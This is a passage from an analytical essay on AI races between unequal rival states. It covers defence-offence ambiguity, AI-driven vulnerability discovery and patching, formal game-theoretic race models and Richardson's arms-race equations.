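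Hypothetical scenarios are also less of a problem than they seem. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated well-known experiments and found no sign that making a situation hypothetical substantially changed the results, but adding detail weakened the effects. A leader who reads a detailed file on a rival may therefore be less swayed by a feeling of strength than a participant who reads three sentences about "Country B".

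These findings are much more useful for judging the direction of an effect than its size. They also apply better to governments than to companies, because Kertzer's comparison covered political elites, not chief executives. None of the experiments concerns AI. Unlike a neighbour's first nuclear bomb, which is plainly a weapon, a rival's new model may look like a weapon, a product or both.

### Two frightened rivals

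The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. The follower may well feel vulnerable, as Chinese respondents did, but the leader can feel threatened too, and its strength may make it more suspicious.

In the trust calculation, the two rivals can race for different reasons. The follower may race because it has so much to lose, and the leader because it distrusts its rival, even though it could take more risk. Effects as small as those Pomeroy found would change a leader's decision only if it was already close to its threshold.

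A longer lead may therefore not make the leading country feel safer. If Pomeroy is right, American officials who respond to their fear of China by increasing American power could become more afraid and give China more reason to feel exposed. The officials' alarm would then be poor evidence that the United States was losing its lead.

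## Whether AI built for defence can be told from AI built for attack

An AI model that checks a bank's software for weaknesses is a civilian product, but a military could also use it to look for weaknesses in a rival's power grid. Such dual-use technology complicates the two variables Jervis used to judge how severe a security dilemma is.

Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that outsiders have to work out whether AI is military at all before they can tell whether it is defensive or offensive. For example, a government cannot call a rival's data centre either one until it knows what the data centre is for.

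### The dead zone

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where rivals struggle to agree on limits even if both would gain from them. Their argument depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

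Suppose two governments agree not to build some kind of military AI, and each has to check that the other complies. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. But the same AI is used throughout the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so the inspectors would also learn about other weapons and trade secrets. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than either government could safely show. Each government therefore expects the other to disguise military work as civilian, and keeps building military AI itself.

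Arms control can still work if a technology either has many uses or is hard to identify as civilian or military, but not both. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why states accepted international inspections. Ships have many uses, but a traditional warship looks different from a cargo vessel, so rivals can check on each other from a distance.

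AI may make other weapons harder to identify too. Vaynman and Volpe note that a drone built to monitor crops could, with small changes, carry out military reconnaissance or attacks. A crewless warship needs no living quarters, so it could pass for a cargo vessel.

An article in War on the Rocks warns that AI inspections meant to reassure a rival can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. An exposed follower has more to fear from this because it has less margin for error, so it may refuse inspection out of fear and look as if it is cheating.

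The dead zone is partly within governments' control. They could make military AI look different, for instance by requiring separate hardware. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce such rules.

### From the data centre to the weapon

How well outsiders can tell defensive AI from offensive AI also depends on when they look. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, divides the development of an AI system into four stages.

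| Stage | What outsiders can examine | How well they can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Data, algorithms and compute | Very poorly for algorithms, somewhat better for compute |
| **Trained model** | What the model can do | Less well as models become more general |
| **Complete system** | The software and hardware around the model | Moderately for software, well for hardware |
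| **Deployment** | Who uses the system, and for what | Better if civilian and military versions stay separate |

Computing power is the easiest input to AI to track, because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. But finding a data centre does not show what it is for, since the same chips can simulate the climate or a war. The trained model is a fairly small file, and its owner can adapt it to a military task for much less than it cost to train.

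Specialised hardware reveals more about its purpose than general AI does. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea in 2009 because Aegis could do little against Russian missiles. Its narrow abilities showed that the United States was worried about Iran. A more general AI system that learned to track medium-range missiles might also be able to track long-range ones, so Russia would find the same deployment less reassuring.

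Outsiders can best judge whether AI is built for defence or attack once it is part of a weapon. But a government has to decide whether to race earlier, while its rival is still training the AI and its purpose is hardest to judge.

### Whose AI it is

The same chip can look more or less threatening depending on who owns it. Kot's *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), an Oxford thesis, argues that rivals judge a country's technology partly by how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. State control matters because a company that cannot refuse its government may have to hand over anything it owns.

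From the 1990s the United States approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This policy worked only if American officials could tell civilian uses from military ones. Kot argues that China's companies, state and armed forces became harder to separate, especially under Xi Jinping. The United States then shifted from restricting exports to particular users to restricting advanced chips for the whole country. Officials said the controls of October 2022 were aimed at China's military, but civilian companies also lost access to the chips, and some analysts saw the controls as an attempt to hold back China's economy.

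Kot acknowledges that one case is weak support for a general theory. Officials' existing fear of China may also have made them quicker to see military links in its companies.

Chinese observers have a similar difficulty with American companies. In NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University worries that American AI companies could share their customers' data with the government or the military. Anthropic adds to the ambiguity by wanting the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, but reduces it by having gone to court against the American government in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Beijing cannot be sure that such limits would hold in a crisis.

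### A model that finds flaws

Cyber security is the best place to study the offence-defence balance in AI, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for a flaw in software. The defender then writes a patch to fix it, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

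The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model as an attacker and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, so the test did not show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended one.

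Defenders may also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working exploits for Linux, at a cost of about $1.2 million. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws and submitting patches. An outsider who knew only about the exploits could easily have mistaken the project for preparation for an attack, because only OpenAI's use of the results made it defensive.

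### Finding flaws and fixing them

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more, often towards attackers at first and then towards defenders. An army defending a long border, for example, can cover every gap only if it is large enough. Similarly, if a piece of software has a limited number of flaws, defenders who invest enough can find and fix them all.

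Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. The attackers can use any flaw they have found that the defenders have not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 |

In this example, if defenders fix every flaw they find, more searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If defenders fix only one in ten of the flaws they find, more searching always helps attackers. More searching can help defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

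Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

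The VulnCheck figure leaves out many repairs. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and some maintainers release patches without announcing them. Companies that control their own code can also move faster. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes that year, according to Hackaday. That is nearly 500 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

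A patch protects only the people who install it. In the autumn an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux that attackers could use over the internet without logging in, and Claude wrote a working exploit for it. Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable at the end of the month. Hackaday reports that someone already seemed to be scanning the internet for exposed servers.

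Yet known attacks have not increased as much as reported flaws. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the American government's list of flaws that attackers have used. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks proportionate to the record number of reported flaws. Both sources could miss attacks by government spies, who try to stay hidden. Still, governments may be overestimating how much AI favours attackers, as European leaders overestimated the value of a quick attack before 1914.

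### When defenders go first and a rival is left out

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave early access to large companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In June, after working with the American government, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

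The American government soon took a more direct part in deciding who could have the technology. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying the newer Mythos 5 to any foreign organisation. Anthropic temporarily disabled the model before the two sides reached a settlement. In October Anthropic opened its advanced cyber models to approved security professionals through three levels of access. Chinese-controlled companies had been unable to use its services since 2025.

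China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, cited in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, thought this arrangement left China more exposed because Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies rely on much of the same open-source software as everyone else. Anthropic's partners could learn about flaws early and repair their systems, while Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves. One anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it made sense to give large companies a head start, but a Chinese business outlet compared the fees for access to protection money.

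NDTV Profit reports that by August, officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to China's critical infrastructure, but he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

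But Chen's first warning about AI was that hostile forces could use it to spread rumours and stir up confrontation, threatening China's political system and ideology. Better cyber defences would do little to ease this fear, because it concerns the Communist Party's hold on power as well as the country's safety from attack.

The example of the program with 100 flaws shows how much unequal access matters. Suppose the leader can find 90 per cent of the flaws and the follower 50 per cent, and each fixes everything it finds in its own systems. The leader could then attack the follower through 45 flaws, while the follower could attack the leader through only 5. If the follower's AI improved enough to find 80 per cent, the follower would still be behind but much safer, because the leader could attack it through only 18 flaws.

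This supports the claim that a frightened follower would build AI even with little hope of catching up. Defenders may also need less capable models than attackers. Anthropic says that many widely available models can already find large numbers of software flaws, although they are worse than Mythos at exploiting them. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports tests in which the most capable models adapted an exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models failed.

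China still has some protection without access to Mythos, because patches for open-source software are public and Chinese users can install them. It is more exposed in software that only it uses, and between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. About 30,600 of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished as of November, according to VulnCheck's figures. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal practice, because publishing them would help attackers. But Beijing cannot check who else has seen them, and it could see a long list of unrepaired flaws as a stockpile of weapons.

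China cannot easily reduce its exposure without alarming the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Chinese security companies and universities are responding to the threat from AI by building up both defensive and offensive capabilities. American officials have reason to worry about the offensive ones. Martin describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. Finding such flaws could be the first step towards fixing them or exploiting them.

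### Jervis's four situations, by domain

AI does not fit into just one of Jervis's four situations. The table gives the closest match in each domain.

| Domain | Can outsiders tell defence from attack? | Which is easier? | Closest situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber tools, where repairs are slow** | Rarely | Attack, for now | Doubly dangerous |
| **Cyber tools, where repairs are fast** | Rarely | Possibly defence | A milder dilemma |
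| **AI for biology** | Rarely | Probably attack | Doubly dangerous |
| **AI in specialised weapons** | Often, from the hardware | Depends on the weapon | No dilemma, or doubly stable |
| **General-purpose models** | No | Depends on later use | A dilemma of uncertain severity |

Vaynman and Volpe point out that a model built to discover drugs could help design a pathogen without any visible change at the laboratory. Attack is probably easier than defence in biology because vaccines take time to develop and distribute. But a pathogen could spread to the attacker's own population, so governments have less reason to use one than to use a cyber weapon.

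Leading developers compete mainly over general-purpose models. ChinaTalk notes that some of Mythos's cyber abilities came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A country that builds such a model for economic growth may therefore gain a means of attack without intending to. General-purpose AI also has no purely defensive version that a country seeking only security could build to show its peaceful intentions.

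## What formal models predict when the rivals are unequal

Most formal models of AI races concern how much danger rivals will accept to win. They usually treat each side's capability as fixed, so a follower can go faster only by taking less care, not by spending more. The models therefore better explain why a follower would be reckless than why it would invest heavily.

A follower in these models can match the leader's choice to race or hold back. It can also cut corners, taking risks that the leader does not, or give up because trying to win would be too dangerous.

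### Trading safety for speed

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

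A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, where *s* is the leader's safety level, while losing is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, which gives

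*s* = Δ / *e*

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. If enmity is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 leads to an 80 per cent chance of disaster, a gap of 0.4 to a 20 per cent chance, and a gap of 0.5 or more to none. The follower never wins, but when it is close behind it makes the leader reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation depends only on the follower's. With a gap of 0.4, doubling the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent, even if the leader hardly minds losing. So a follower that strongly fears losing can make the leader's AI more dangerous.

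Additional rivals usually make the race more dangerous too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

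### What the rivals know

A race can be safer when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, because cutting corners then brings too little advantage to justify the risk. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Weak teams take the risks when capabilities are private, whereas public capabilities lead teams to take risks if they can see that the race is close.

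These results assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. If *m* is 30, the same lead wins about 95 per cent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

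When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above 6. When luck matters more, two states that know they are close gain less from cutting corners and become careful again, while a weak state that does not know its rival's capability keeps taking risks.

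A follower may therefore give up if it can see how far behind it is, but cut corners if it has to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with America's mistaken belief that it was behind in long-range missiles. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example fits the model only loosely, because it shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up building but doesn't show that it makes builders less careful.

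In the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are also dangerous, both sides take less care, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Safety falls by 45 per cent when neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's conduct matters as much as the winner's.

### When a follower gambles

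States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or keep learning. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. The winner receives 0, the loser receives −*e*, and both receive −1 if there is a disaster.

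A simplified version shows the follower's choice. Suppose it will lose if it waits. Deploying now would win with probability *w*, cause a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise leave it to lose anyway. The gamble is worthwhile when

*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*)

A follower with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster gambles if its enmity is above 0.2. If it is further behind and has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.67. A distant follower therefore usually gives up, unless it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster. A follower that would suffer more from defeat will gamble in some cases where a better-protected one would wait.

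The full model gives similar results. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up because it no longer needs to gamble. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The findings differ because an equal rival in this model has a good chance of mastering the technology first, which gives it a reason to be patient.

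Making the technology safer can also bring a follower back into the race. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity of 0.3, the follower can hold back only if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 17 per cent. Cutting that risk from 18 to 16 per cent would lead both sides to deploy the most powerful version they could.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people behave this way. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played rival companies in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development,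 up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, a rival's unsafe choice was the best predictor of a player's own. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the other was associated with more than 80 per cent higher odds that the first would choose unsafe development next.

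The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being behind did not increase the odds. Players who were behind also had less to lose, because only those who won or tied could suffer the penalty, so they may have chosen unsafe development for that reason rather than out of fear.

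### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Modellers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust cannot solve, or a trust dilemma, mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous racing is.

A report from the research organisation RAND shows how the same model can produce either game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating against a country that holds back is worthwhile when

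(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *x* is 0.3 and that being first is worth 100 more than being second. A country that accelerates alone then has an expected gain of 20. If the danger causes a loss of 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it causes a loss of 25, they are in a trust dilemma, and joint restraint is stable, meaning that neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. A joint race is stable in both cases, because once one country accelerates, the other cannot avoid the loss by holding back.

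Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs for later work, but their formula also applies to each country separately. Suppose the danger is a loss of 16, and being first is worth 100 more to the follower and 60 more to the leader. Accelerating alone gains the follower 20, which outweighs the danger, but gains the leader only 12, which does not. The leader would hold back if the follower did, but the follower accelerates whatever the leader does, so the leader accelerates too. One country with enough at stake can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

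They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which both countries earn something from ordinary AI in each round. Joint restraint is easier when AGI seems distant, provided that careful development earns more in the meantime. In the example where the loss from the danger is 16 and the gain is 20, careful development has to earn 4 more per round if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is only 10 per cent, 0.44 more is enough.

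In the prisoner's dilemma in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a country is more exposed if its rival's capability reduces its security more. But greater exposure does not change how much security the country gains by adding to its own capability, so an exposed follower has the same incentive to build as a well-protected one.

In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman derive from the dangers of a race, each state receives 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. Because this trust threshold is so low, Katzke and Futerman think imperfect checks on compliance could be enough. But they give both states the same payoffs. If the follower received −20 instead of 0 for holding back alone, its threshold would rise to 72 per cent.

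For Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the danger does not discourage racing at all. Two states compete to deploy AGI worth *V*. It is safe with probability π, costs *I* to deploy, and causes damage *D* to both states if it fails. If the state that deploys second would still receive a share *S* of the value, the payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

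second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. States may then deploy an AI they expect to leave them worse off, because they expect to do even worse if their rival deploys first.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, every increase of 10 in *D*, the harm from a disaster, adds 1 to the value of deploying first.

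Tan's result assumes that each state compares deploying first only with being beaten. If both states could wait while safety research continued, the danger would fall and would no longer cancel out of the comparison. Tan argues that this option disappears once a race starts, because each side expects the other to go ahead. The same payoffs can therefore produce different games, depending on whether each state believes the other might still stop.

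### A model with an explicit gap

Roussel and colleagues' model includes the size of the leader's advantage and allows the danger to outweigh the prize. A leading state and a following state each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a winner that paused has no such risk. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if either loses control, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from losing control.

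If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the amount of luck. Racing against a rival that pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. This is the same contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with a decisiveness of 1/σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but since someone always wins in their formula, it really measures uncertainty about who will win.

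Let *r* be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, the state pauses too when

*C* ≥ *W* × *r* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1

If the rival races, the state still pauses when

*C* ≥ 0.85 × *W* × *r* × (exp(*B*) − 1) / 0.15 − 1

Both thresholds rise with the rival's chance of winning. The leader is more likely to win, so the follower must consider loss of control worse than the leader must before it will pause. The table gives examples for a small gap and a large one, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

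| | Small gap (0.05) | Large gap (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice** | 62% | 95% |
| **Leader's chance of winning if it pauses and the follower races** | 27% | 82% |
| **Leader pauses if the follower pauses** | *C* ≥ 0.96 | Always |
| **Follower pauses if the leader pauses** | *C* ≥ 2.22 | *C* ≥ 3.93 |
| **Leader pauses if the follower races** | *C* ≥ 6.45 | Always |
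| **Follower pauses if the leader races** | *C* ≥ 11.28 | *C* ≥ 17.79 |

With the small gap, both states race if *C* is below 2.22, though for part of that range the leader would join a pause if the follower did. Between 2.22 and 6.45 they are in a trust dilemma, where a joint race and a joint pause are both stable and the follower does whatever it expects the leader to do. Above 6.45 the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower pauses too.

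With the large gap, the leader always pauses because it will probably win anyway. If *C* is below 3.93, the follower cuts corners and races alone, which raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. If *C* is above 3.93, the follower pauses too.

The chance of losing control is 15 per cent when both developers race, but less than 3 per cent when only the distant follower races, because the follower usually loses to a careful leader.

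The trust dilemma exists only if the gap is below about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. With a larger gap, cutting corners is no longer enough to give the follower an even chance against a leader that pauses. This counts against the claim that unequal rivals get caught in a spiral, because the model predicts mutual fear only when they are close. It does support the idea that a follower may race even when it is far behind. A leader that underestimates its lead might still race, since it would think the gap was small.

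A pause is easier to achieve when luck plays a larger role. If σ doubles to 0.2 in the small-gap case, both states race only if *C* is below 0.98, and a joint pause is the only stable outcome once *C* is above 1.77. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause easier. If *W* falls to 0.7 and σ stays at 0.1, the trust dilemma begins at *C* = 1.26 and ends at *C* = 4.21.

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *W*, but each state's thresholds depend only on its own *W*, so the model can also represent unequal vulnerability. In the large-gap case, a follower with a *W* of 0.5, perhaps because nuclear weapons protect its independence, joins a pause when *C* reaches 1.47. A follower with a *W* of 1, which would lose everything else it values, waits until *C* reaches 3.93. A follower with a *W* of 2, which expects defeat to bring conquest, waits until 8.87.

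A secure leader also shrinks the trust dilemma. In the small-gap case, lowering only the leader's *W* to 0.5 limits the dilemma to values of *C* between 2.22 and 2.72. Above 2.72, the leader is willing to pause alone, so the follower no longer has to trust it.

However, a "pause" in this model means slower, safer development, and a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. A distant follower therefore has a strong reason to reject a pause, since joining would leave it with a 5 per cent chance of winning. It would probably prefer an agreement that stopped both states from building superintelligence.

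We also cannot tell from the model whether a follower races out of fear or greed. *W* is the difference between winning safely and losing safely, and it can be large because losing would be very bad or because winning would be very good. The same is true of *A* − *B* in the RAND model. Two followers with the same difference would make the same choices even if one were driven by fear and the other by greed, so only evidence about their motives can distinguish them.

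## What nuclear arms-race theory says and how much of it transfers

The classic theory of arms races describes how much each side builds, which most models of AI races leave out. Its founder, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, was a Quaker who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Richardson's model

In Richardson's model, a country adds arms because its rival has them and because of its own grievances, and it cuts arms because they are a burden. If *x* is the leader's stock of arms and *y* is the follower's, they change over time at the rates

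d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − α*x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − β*y* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure the burden of each country's own arms, and *g* and *h* are each country's grievance, which is negative if the country is contented.

Suppose the follower has no grievance and arms only because the leader does:

d*x*/d*t* = 0.4*y* − *x* + 2

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *y*

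The two countries settle where both rates are zero, so *x* = 2 / (1 − 0.4*l*) and *y* = *lx*. The table shows the result for a calm follower and a frightened one. It also includes an ambitious follower, which reacts as mildly as the calm one but has a grievance of 1.9.

| Follower | Reaction (*l*) | Grievance (*h*) | Leader's arms | Follower's arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
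| **Frightened** | 0.9 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| **Ambitious** | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Fear alone gives the follower four times as many arms, and the leader responds by adding more of its own. The leader cannot tell from the totals whether the follower is frightened or ambitious. It could find out by cutting its own arms by 1 and holding them at that level, since a frightened follower would then cut 0.9 and an ambitious one only 0.3. But a leader that suspects ambition will not want to make that cut.

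The countries settle at a stable level only if

αβ > *kl*

or, in words, if the burdens of arming outweigh the reactions. In the example this requires *l* to be below 2.5. Above that, both stocks grow without limit. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, points out that an unstable pair can race even when both countries are content. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

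Richardson also considered a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two stocks rather than to the size of its rival's, and he called this motive rivalry, as distinct from fear. A follower driven by rivalry has no reason to react once it catches up, while one driven by fear still faces the leader's weapons. The rivalry version always stabilizes, but real arms races occur, so Richardson thought it could not be the whole explanation.

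### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a combined £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The model implies that yearly growth should rise linearly with total spending, and it did, but the test used only four data points. Richardson also gave the two alliances identical coefficients because they were similar in size, so he did not test what happens between unequal rivals.

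Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that spending could also follow the same accelerating curve because of pressure from each country's own arms industry, or because both countries fear a third. Most surveys of later research have found limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of Richardson's type. Spending by India and Pakistan appeared to fit such equations better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers.

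Richardson said that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think." The equations are more useful for working out what fear would lead people to do than for proving that people acted out of fear.

Smith also discusses the life-dinner principle, an idea from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs that closely resembles the claim about unequal vulnerability. A fox chasing a rabbit runs for its dinner, but the rabbit runs for its life, so natural selection presses harder on the rabbit. Smith sees a parallel in wars such as Vietnam, where the weaker side had more at stake. But this pressure makes rabbits better at escaping rather than more like foxes, so having more to lose explains why a follower would try hard, but not why it would try to match the leader.

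### The hydrogen bomb

Nuclear history offers a better test of unequal rivals, because the United States began with a monopoly. The table gives both countries' total warheads and those on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the other country in about half an hour. The totals come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP republished. The missile figures come from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* and Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997).

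| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American ICBM warheads | Soviet ICBM warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1949** | 235 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **1957** | 6,444 | 660 | 0 | 0 |
| **1960** | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 | 2 |
| **1961** | 24,126 | 2,471 | 60 | 11 |
| **1962** | 27,387 | 3,322 | 213 | 38 |
| **1964** | 31,056 | 5,221 | 952 | 201 |

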